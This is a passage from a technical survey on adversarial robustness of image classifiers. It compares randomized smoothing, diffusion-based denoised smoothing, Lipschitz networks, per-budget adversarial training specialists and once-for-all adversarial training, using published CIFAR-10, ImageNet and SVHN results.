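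*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trains the base classifier to make the certified radius large. A count of votes doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so it provides no gradient. MACER instead averages the probabilities that the network gives each class over 16 noisy copies of an image, and puts those averages into the radius formula. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss for each correctly classified image whose radius falls short of a target. Images past the target incur no penalty, which keeps training away from the region near p = 1 where Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep. Training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 took 62 hours, compared with 83 hours for SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier during training, and 1.3 hours for plain training on noise. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021)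 replaces the noisy copies with a calculation of how the noise spreads through the network, with slightly lower accuracy.

Better training doesn't remove the dependence on σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give the certified accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks trained in both ways, in per cent, at a series of ℓ2 radii:

| Training | σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
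|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.25 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain noise | 0.5 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Plain noise | 1.0 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| MACER | 0.25 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MACER | 0.5 | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0 |
| MACER | 1.0 | 39.5 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 |

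Under both kinds of training, σ = 0.25 is best up to a radius of 0.5, and σ = 1.0 is best from 1.5 onwards. The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. A certificate at radius 2.0 requires σ = 1.0, which with MACER lowers accuracy at radius zero from 78.7% to 39.5%.

ImageNet shows the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues found σ = 0.25 best at a radius of 0.5, with 49% certified accuracy, σ = 0.5 best at 1.0, with 37%, and σ = 1.0 best at 3.0, with 12%. (Their summary table also gives σ = 0.5 as the best choice at 2.0, with 19%. This must be a slip, since the ceiling there is 1.9, and Zhai and colleagues list the same 19% under σ = 1.0.)

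A single smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy at every budget, but that accuracy is competitive in only part of the range. Training a separate network for each noise level σ recreates the set of specialists, with one per noise level instead of one per budget. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ vary from one input to the next, which requires certifying the choice of σ as well.

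### Average certified radius

Because the curves cross, Zhai and colleagues also summarized each model by its average certified radius. This is the mean radius over the test set, counting images the model misclassifies as zero, and it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. At σ = 0.25, MACER scored 0.556, compared with 0.416 for plain training on noise.

Average certified radius became the usual evidence of progress. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the base model and claimed the best results in the field. Seven of them based that claim on average certified radius alone, without an improvement at every radius.

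Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon average certified radius, and their simplest example is hard to rebut. It compares two classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes. The first is useless because it always predicts the same class. It gets a radius of zero on the half of the images it misclassifies and the largest radius the sampling allows on the other half, since every vote agrees. The second is a good classifier that gives the correct label 90% of the votes on every image. At σ = 1 and with 50 samples per image, the useless classifier scores 0.565 and the good one 0.544. With 100 samples the order reverses, to 0.750 and 0.756. The useless classifier leads again at 200 samples and stays ahead as the number of samples grows.

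The cause is that Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image lengthens its radius about as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Training methods had improved results on easy images at the expense of hard ones. At σ = 0.5, the best earlier method, CAT-RS, had a larger average radius than plain noise training (0.757 against 0.562) but lower accuracy at radius zero (62.3% against 68.7%). Sun and colleagues then designed a training method that discards hard images, and it reached the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels.

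They recommend reporting, at each radius, the best certified accuracy over all values of σ. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but it describes a collection of models, and no single smoothed classifier in the table above attains the best figure in every column. Someone certifying one model needs the certified accuracy curve at the σ that model will use. They also propose publishing the distribution of p over the test set, which suits this purpose better because a reader can use it to compute the radii for any number of samples.

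### Denoised smoothing with a diffusion model

Denoised smoothing avoids training a classifier on noisy inputs. A separate network, the denoiser, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier together.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise, and their training covers a wide range of noise levels. The network takes the noise level as an extra input, in the form of a timestep t. At step t, the training image is √a_t times the clean image plus √(1 − a_t) times standard noise, where a_t is a known number. Dividing by √a_t leaves the clean image plus noise of variance (1 − a_t)/a_t, so the right timestep for smoothing is the one at which

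$$\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}=\sigma^2 .$$

Each vote then takes one pass through the denoiser at this timestep and one through the classifier. Running all the diffusion steps, as in image generation, lowered accuracy. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the fresh noise that each step adds, which leads the model to invent details.

The denoiser is a conditioned model, and its setting is the noise level. The defender adds the noise and so always knows the right setting, whereas the strength of an attack is unknown. Carlini and colleagues also compared it with specialists. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise, and measured how often an unchanged classifier gave the correct label to the cleaned images:

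| Noise in the denoiser's training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| All three levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Full range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A specialist did little better than guessing at noise levels other than its own. The denoiser trained on the full range beat each specialist at that specialist's own level, by 6.5 to 12.2 percentage points. This is encouraging for the idea that one conditioned model can replace several specialists, but the noise here is random, and a network may share what it learns less easily across attack strengths.

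On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3.0, it certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4%, probably because the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is heavy. The same denoiser and classifier work for every σ, so trying another noise level needs no training, but the trade-off remains. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced the share of images certified at radius 0.5 from 71.1% to 50.0%.

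The larger networks also slow the sampling. The CIFAR-10 pair processed 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card. At 100,000 copies per image, sampling takes two minutes for each test image and two weeks for the whole test set.

### Lipschitz networks

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a network that turns an image x into a list of class scores F(x), with lengths measured in ℓ2, this means

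$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The certificate follows in two steps. If the score list moves by a distance s, the margin between two classes changes by at most √2·s, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. A change of length ‖δ‖₂ therefore lowers the margin by at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. If m(x) is the margin over the closest rival, the prediction can't change within

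$$R=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With L = 1, margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give radii just over 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, the usual test budgets on CIFAR-10. The margin comes from a single pass through the network, so certifying an input takes no more computation than classifying it, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes. The certificate is also deterministic, and the deployed model is the network itself, with no voting or abstentions.

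Smoothing uses the same principle. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier, so it can't fall to zero before the image has moved σΦ⁻¹(p). Smoothing gets a known Lipschitz constant from the noise but requires sampling, while a Lipschitz network gets its constant from its layers.

Every network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Builders instead multiply the layers' constants, which gives an upper bound that can be loose. In the one-input network from the previous section, the true radius at x = 2 is 1.5. The margin there is 0.5 and its slope never exceeds 1, so the exact constant certifies a radius of 0.5. The two layers each have a constant of √2, so their product is 2, which certifies a radius of only 0.25.

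Lipschitz networks keep the product under control during training. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged and so have a constant of exactly 1. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because it raises the margin and the constant together. The network has to separate the classes while changing slowly everywhere, and it often lacks the capacity to do so. *LiST* (2026) makes the same complaint about fixing L at 1, which hinders the network from producing large margins. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, observe that such networks tend to underfit even their training data. They added large orthogonal layers and trained on extra images from a diffusion model. Their comparison on CIFAR-10, with budgets in ℓ2, includes these networks:

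| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 20 (2021) | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL Large (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 73.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| CHORD LiResNet, by Hu and colleagues (2023) | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 53.5% |

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) have since surpassed the result in the last row. In *LipNeXt*, they claim the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters and report a gain of up to 8% in certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

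A Lipschitz network has no σ to set, but its design and training still favour some budgets over others. SOC 20's clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher than AOL Large's, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 13 points lower.

### Comparing the certificates

Smoothing still certified more images than the 2023 Lipschitz networks at the larger radii. Carlini and colleagues used smoothing to certify 63.8% at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on denoised images. CHORD LiResNet certified 53.5% at 108/255, or about 0.42, so it can't exceed that at 0.5. The published figures don't show which method certified more at 0.25. Smoothing certified 76.7%, and CHORD LiResNet lies somewhere between its 66.6% at 72/255 and its 78.1% at 36/255.

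Both methods reduce clean accuracy. The strongest classifier that Carlini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 labels 97.9% of the original test images correctly. The off-the-shelf smoothed classifier built from it certified 88.1% at radius zero with σ = 0.25, 77.0% with σ = 0.5 and 49.5% with σ = 1.0.

All these radii are in ℓ2, so a claim about ℓ∞ needs a conversion. By this conversion, a CIFAR-10 image is certified at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 only if its ℓ2 radius is at least 1.74. The highest certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues list at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 is 23.1%, well below the 35.49% that bound propagation reached at ℓ∞ 8/255.

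The conversion loses much less at 2/255. The perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most 0.43, so a certified radius of 0.5 covers it. After fine-tuning, the strongest classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at that radius, and therefore at 2/255 in ℓ∞. This nearly equals the 66.04% of the best network in the previous section, and the classifier has higher clean accuracy, at 91.2% against 83.54%. However, it had learned from a large outside collection of images. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8%.

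## Adversarial training with one model for each budget

The certified networks in the last two sections each did best near their training budget or noise level. Plain adversarial training also fits a network to one budget, so covering several budgets requires a separate network for each. A single conditioned model would have to replace all of these networks.

### Five specialists at five budgets

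Hou and Liu trained five copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.17 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, each with a different ℓ∞ budget. They attacked each copy with 20-step PGD at all five budgets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Trained at | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 32.41 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 | 65.64 |
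| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 | 69.25 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 | 70.62 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 |

In four of the five columns, the specialist trained for that column's budget scores highest. The exception is 4/255, where the 8/255 specialist leads by 0.20 points, or 20 images out of 10,000, which is too few to mean much. On WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, the 4/255 specialist leads at its own budget by half a point.

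Training at too small a budget loses more accuracy than training at too large a one. At 8/255, the 1/255 specialist falls 22.6 points short of the matched one, while the 8/255 specialist falls only 6.5 points short at 1/255 and 11.0 points short on clean images. A defender who had to use one of these networks at every budget would do best with the 4/255 specialist, which is never more than 6.6 points behind the matched one.

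The five matched accuracies average 73.96%, but no single classifier achieves all five. A defender can get them only by knowing the attack strength in advance and choosing the network trained for it. A defender who expects no attack and uses the ordinary network gets 95.09% accuracy if there is none, but 0.00% if the attacker uses a budget of 8/255.

### An exact example of the conflict

A small invented problem shows how two budgets can conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of two numbers, or features. The first feature equals y with probability 0.85 and −y otherwise. The second is always 0.1y, so it agrees with the label every time but is ten times smaller. Only four inputs can occur:

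| Input | Label | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | +1 | 42.5% |
| (1, −0.1) | −1 | 7.5% |
| (−1, −0.1) | −1 | 42.5% |
| (−1, 0.1) | +1 | 7.5% |

A classifier with 100% accuracy at ε = 0 labels all four inputs correctly, so it outputs +1 at (1, 0.1) and −1 at (1, −0.1). These two inputs differ by 0.2 in the second feature and are otherwise the same. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore turn either one into the other and make the classifier wrong on both. The same is true of the two inputs whose first feature is −1, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 0%, however complicated it is.

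A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature is right on 85% of inputs. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can shrink that feature from 1 to 0.5 but can't change its sign, so robust accuracy is also 85%. No classifier does better at this budget, because each of the two inputs in a pair lies inside the other's ball. A classifier can therefore be robustly correct on at most one of them, and the best choice is the more common one. That choice makes it wrong on the rarer one even without an attack, so a classifier that reaches 85% at ε = 0.5 also has only 85% accuracy at ε = 0.

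### The trade-off in published theory

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses a similar construction with many weak features instead of one. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version in which one strong feature equals the label with probability 0.9. The average of each weak feature is shifted only slightly towards the label, but together the weak features predict the label better than the strong one does. If each average is shifted by η, an attacker with ε = 2η can reverse all the shifts. A classifier that relies only on the weak features then has an accuracy of at most 1%, according to *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020). More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it remains even for the best possible classifier.

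The same 2020 paper calls the original construction somewhat misleading because it suggests that non-robust features alone can give the best accuracy. The same objection applies to the two-feature example above. In real images, neither kind of feature is likely to be perfect, and an ordinary network uses both. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* gives some evidence of this. When a network was allowed to use more and more weakly correlated features, ordinary accuracy rose beyond a certain point and robustness fell. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) derives, for certain models, that features both useful and non-robust cause the whole trade-off. It leaves open how to find these features and what robust features could replace them.

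Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. For the 8/255 specialist under PGD at 8/255, natural error is 15.93% and boundary error is at least 40.97%. The ordinary network has a natural error of 4.91%, and all the rest is boundary error.

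"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate between intervals of width ε. The perfectly accurate classifier has 100% robust error, because a perturbation of at most ε can always move an input into an interval with the other label. A classifier that always predicts the same label has natural and robust error of 50% each.

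In both this example and the two-feature one, the attacker can change an input enough that its true class changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is too small for that, at about a quarter of the limit set by Risse and colleagues' closest pair of images. Some function therefore labels every CIFAR-10 image correctly under all perturbations within that budget. The conflict between the five specialists must come largely from what a network can learn from the training images, so better training could reduce it.

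### Simpler remedies

The cheapest remedy is to train one ordinary network on a mixture of budgets, drawing a new ε as training goes on. Unlike a conditioned model, the network gets no information about which budget applies. Another option is to keep the budget at 8/255 and change the loss. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their two-part error, has a weight for this purpose. In the form given by Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, its loss on an image x with label y is

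$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

where x′ is an attacked copy of the image, p is the list of class probabilities from the network, and KL measures how much the two lists differ. A larger λ favours robustness over clean accuracy.

Other remedies combine several networks. An ensemble merges their predictions, usually by averaging. In a mixture of experts, an additional component weighs the networks differently for each input, and MoRE applies this idea to robust networks. Hou and Liu tested all of these on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and PGD, along with two other training methods, MART and NuAT:

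| Method | Parameters | Mean | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, each at its own budget | 55.87M | 73.96 | 95.09 | 86.80 | 79.28 | 65.51 | 43.10 |
| Varied budgets | 11.17M | 71.23 | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| TRADES, λ = 2.0 | 11.17M | 67.56 | 81.92 | 78.00 | 73.51 | 62.89 | 41.50 |
| TRADES, λ = 0.2 | 11.17M | 39.08 | 91.49 | 62.74 | 27.58 | 10.27 | 3.31 |
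| MART, λ = 5.0 | 11.17M | 68.23 | 80.92 | 77.36 | 73.46 | 64.57 | 44.85 |
| NuAT | 11.17M | 69.65 | 80.23 | 77.61 | 75.10 | 69.13 | 46.18 |
| Ensemble | 55.87M | 65.14 | 94.46 | 87.27 | 73.95 | 49.89 | 20.13 |
| MoRE | 55.87M | 67.75 | 84.52 | 77.10 | 72.80 | 63.10 | 41.22 |

Varied-budget training comes surprisingly close to the five specialists, with a mean only 2.7 points below theirs, and at 4/255 it beats the matched specialist by 1.5 points. Its main weakness is clean accuracy, which is 7.5 points below the ordinary network's. It behaves much like the 4/255 specialist, with slightly lower clean accuracy and a few more points at 8/255. A conditioned model might close these gaps, and Hou and Liu's own conditioned model reaches a mean of 74.66% when it is given the attack strength.

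Changing the TRADES weight λ moves the network along the trade-off but doesn't improve it. At every budget, the 8/255 specialist beats TRADES with λ = 2.0, and the 1/255 specialist beats TRADES with λ = 0.2. In these results, changing the training budget is a better way to get a different balance. Hou and Liu cite Gowal and colleagues (2020) for the same conclusion, although that work found the two approaches comparable. In Yang and colleagues' tests at 8/255, TRADES was 1.2 points less accurate than plain adversarial training on clean images and 0.3 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

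The ensemble has five times as many parameters as one specialist, yet its results resemble those of the 1/255 specialist, probably because networks trained at small budgets give more confident predictions and so dominate the average. MoRE's results are closer to those of the 8/255 specialist, but worse at every attacked budget.

NuAT and MART both beat the matched specialist at 8/255, so a specialist's robust accuracy is not an upper limit on what one network can achieve at that budget. But PGD can overstate how robust a training method makes a model. Yang and colleagues also tested GAIR-AT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. It was 9.8 points ahead of plain adversarial training under 20-step PGD but 7.6 points behind under AutoAttack. MART was slightly ahead under PGD and 2.1 points behind under AutoAttack.

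### What the set costs

Five ResNet-18 specialists take up about 213 megabytes, compared with 43 for one. The extra training is a bigger burden than the storage. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. At that rate, training four adversarial specialists and one ordinary network takes as much compute as 37 ordinary training runs of the same length. Training a specialist for every whole-number budget from 0 to 8/255 would take as much as 73 runs, and the networks would have about 100 million parameters in total. Classifying an image takes no more compute than with a single network, because the defender runs only the chosen specialist, whereas an ensemble runs all its networks.

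Hou and Liu call this approach intractable for a continuous range of budgets, but their figures suggest that a few models could do nearly as well as one for each budget. The specialists for 0, 2/255 and 8/255, each used where it does best, come within one point of all five matched figures and have a mean of 73.80%. Training these three would take as much compute as 19 ordinary runs. The 8/255 specialist is also the best of the five at 5, 6 and 7/255, although a specialist trained for one of those budgets might beat it. The table has no figures between 0 and 1/255, where the ordinary network loses 37 points and another specialist might be useful.

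A short list of budgets doesn't help a defender who can't tell how strong the attack will be. This problem is harder than storage, and a conditioned model has it too.

### Larger networks and more data

The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness has shrunk a good deal since 2017. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 adversarially robust CIFAR-10 networks for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These are some of them, with the best known estimate of robust accuracy under attack:

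| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, by Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| ResNet-18 (2022) | none | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
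| WideResNet-94-16 (2024), the leader | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean and robust accuracy have improved together. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the leader, has clean accuracy 6.5 points higher and robust accuracy 29.7 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network. No entry is more recent than 2024. With MeanSparse added, the leading network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10% and put the modified network in second place.

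Two other entries mix a robust network with an ordinary one. The better known, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, so a well-designed combination can gain about 1.5 points of clean accuracy over the leader while losing 4 points of robust accuracy. Hou and Liu's ensemble result therefore doesn't apply to every way of combining networks.

The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for comparison has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, only 1.1 points above the leader. This gap understates the accuracy lost to robustness, since the leader is far larger and was trained on 300 million more images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the RobustBench models with the best ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust ℓ∞ networks are on average 5.85 points below the best ordinary network, which has 99.50% clean accuracy. The average gap between a robust network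 and an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture is 7.59 points. On CIFAR-100, that gap is 17.47 points, and the RobustBench leader has only 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

Scaling further would bring slow gains. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

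where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on how realistic those images are. The last term remains however large N and D become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leader needed.

They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy is also about 90%. Roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. The human study was small, and the plateau is an extrapolation. But if both estimates are about right, some conflict at 8/255 is unavoidable, even though no two real images of different classes are that close together.

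RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞ only at 8/255, so it can't show whether a 2/255 specialist trained on the same 300 million images would beat the leader at 2/255. But the leader can be compared with the small specialists. If its true robust accuracy at 8/255 is close to 73.71%, its accuracy at 4/255 is about that high or higher, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. That is well above the 65.51% of Hou and Liu's matched specialist. A defender with enough computing power might therefore gain more from one large network trained for 8/255 than from five small ones, although the leader has more than 28 times as many parameters as a ResNet-18.

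### Robust overfitting

An adversarially trained network can keep improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. This is robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). It typically starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Clean test accuracy may still be rising at that point, so monitoring it does not reveal the overfitting. The standard remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on attacked images held back from training.

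Hou and Liu's baselines are at risk of this. They trained every network for 200 passes through the data and cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150, so training continued for 100 passes after the first cut. They don't mention early stopping, and cite Rice and colleagues only for the effect of model size. Their weight decay, which limits overfitting by pulling the weights towards zero, was also 25 times weaker than Bartoldson and colleagues'.

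The results fit that suspicion. Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10 specialist for 8/255 has 86.40% clean accuracy and 45.09% under 20-step PGD. Yang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10, a network of similar size with the same kind of training, has almost the same clean accuracy (87.02%), but its robust accuracy is 12.4 points higher, at 57.50%. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 specialist also does poorly. It has only 31.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, while *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18.

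Overfitting may not be the only cause. A weak attack during training would also lower robust accuracy, and Hou and Liu don't say how many steps their training attack used. Measuring robust accuracy after each pass through the data would show whether it peaked early.

Whatever the cause, these specialists are weak baselines at 8/255, so a conditioned model could match them there and still be less robust than a well-trained specialist. Overfitting could also explain part of the varied-budget network's lead at 4/255, because varying the attack size makes the training images harder to memorize.

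## Once-for-all adversarial training: one model conditioned on a loss weight

Training fixes a specialist model's balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced OAT, a method that lets users choose this balance after training. OAT trains one network that takes a number λ between 0 and 1 as an extra input. Setting λ to 0 favours clean accuracy, and setting it to 1 favours robust accuracy.

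Wang and colleagues' claim to be the first to achieve this is slightly too strong. A few months earlier, *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) had described a classifier with an adjustable noise level. The classifier rebuilds each small patch of an image from learned templates and adds random noise. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise level from 0 to 1.75 lowered clean accuracy from 89.2% to 85.1% and raised accuracy under CW, a standard optimization attack, from 20.9% to 46.2% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). But Nandy and colleagues added the noise only after training, whereas OAT and the conditioned models that followed it include the setting in training.

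### A loss weight is not a budget

OAT's λ is the weight on the adversarial part of the training loss:

$$L(x,y,\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,L_c+\lambda\,L_a .$$

Here L_c is the loss on the clean image and L_a is the loss on the same image after a PGD attack. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and at λ = 1 it is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The attack's budget is 8/255 at every λ, both in training and in testing, so a setting of 0.5 does not correspond to a budget of 4/255. (The Threat Conditional Network of 2026 takes the budget itself as its input.)

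The difference matters even in a very small problem. Take the invented example from the previous section, with a large feature of size 1 that is right 85% of the time and a small feature of size 0.1 that is always right. Add a middle feature of size 0.4 that is right 95% of the time. A classifier that relies on one feature alone has these errors:

| Feature used | Error at ε = 0 | Error at ε = 0.2 | Error at ε = 0.5 |
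|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Large | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Suppose we choose among these classifiers by a weighted error, with weight 1 − λ on the error at ε = 0 and weight λ on the error at ε = 0.5. The weighted error is 100λ for the small feature, 5 + 95λ for the middle one and 15 for the large one. The small feature has the lowest weighted error for λ below 0.15, and the large one has the lowest above that. The middle feature never has the lowest weighted error, although it is the best choice at ε = 0.2. Varying the weight on the error at one large budget can therefore miss the best classifier for a smaller budget.

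Real networks combine many features, so λ may act less abruptly on them. But the TRADES results in the previous section suggest the same conclusion, since lowering the loss weight worked less well than lowering the training budget.

### How λ enters the network

For each training image, OAT draws a value of λ at random from the set {0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1}. It attacks the image with PGD, computes the loss with that λ as the weight, and gives the network the same λ as an input. Each batch therefore trains the network at several values of λ.

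OAT gives the network each value of λ in the set as its own vector of 128 numbers, instead of as a plain number. The vectors are chosen to be nearly at right angles to one another. As a result, the vector for 0.1 is no closer to the vector for 0.2 than to the vector for 1. On CIFAR-10, this encoding raised the best clean accuracy from 92.53% with the plain number to 93.68%. Wang and colleagues don't explain how a value outside the set, such as 0.15, gets its vector.

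The vector then adjusts the network's internal values through feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, a technique from visual reasoning. Each layer of an image classifier produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records where one learned pattern occurs. FiLM multiplies every value in channel c by one number and adds another:

$$\mathrm{FiLM}(h_c)=\gamma_c\,h_c+\beta_c,\qquad \gamma=g_1(\lambda),\quad \beta=g_2(\lambda).$$

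Here h_c is the channel, and g₁ and g₂ are small two-layer networks that learn which scale and shift to produce for each λ. For example, if γ_c is near zero at some λ, h_c has almost no effect at that setting. The main weights are the same for every λ, so λ only controls how much each channel is scaled and shifted.

### Why OAT needs two batch normalizations

With this design alone, the network's accuracies changed with λ but were much worse than those of networks trained for one λ each. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalization, a standard step that keeps the values in each channel on a common scale. During training, it subtracts the channel's mean over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which the finished network uses instead.

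To see where the conflict lay, they trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 at different fixed values of λ and plotted these running averages for the last normalization layer. The averages for all the non-zero values largely overlapped, but there was a large gap between them and the averages for λ = 0, even at λ = 0.1.

A single normalization has to fit activations from both ordinary and adversarial training. Suppose a channel has mean 0 under ordinary training and mean 4 under adversarial training, both with variance 1. An even mixture has mean 2 and variance 5. After normalization, the ordinary values centre on −0.89 and the adversarial ones on 0.89, and each group has less than half the intended spread. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation only as a conjecture, and it may be incomplete, because FiLM depends on λ and could in principle correct such a shift.

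Their remedy was to give every normalization layer two versions, one for λ = 0 and an adversarial version for every other value, in training and in use. The choice depends only on λ, so even a clean image goes through the adversarial version when λ = 0.1. A further test supports the diagnosis. When they left λ = 0 out of training, a network with one version of each normalization layer came within half a percentage point of the separately trained networks on CIFAR-10. However, its best clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.1% for OAT with two versions.

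The remedy also makes the model's behaviour discontinuous at λ = 0. The network uses the adversarial normalization for every positive λ, however small, and switches to the other one at exactly zero. Tests at small positive values of λ therefore do not show how the model behaves at zero.

### Results on SVHN

Wang and colleagues tested OAT on three image datasets, with their most detailed results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At its most robust setting, the network had 94.43% clean accuracy and 62.16% accuracy under attack. At its most accurate setting, clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher, at 97.07%, but accuracy under attack was 24.8 points lower, at 37.32%. They report that the settings in between performed close to or better than the separately trained networks.

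With only one normalization, changing λ had almost no effect. As λ fell from 1.0 to 0.1, accuracy under attack stayed between 61.81% and 62.62%, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. The network had fitted the attacked images even when a lower λ put more weight on clean accuracy.

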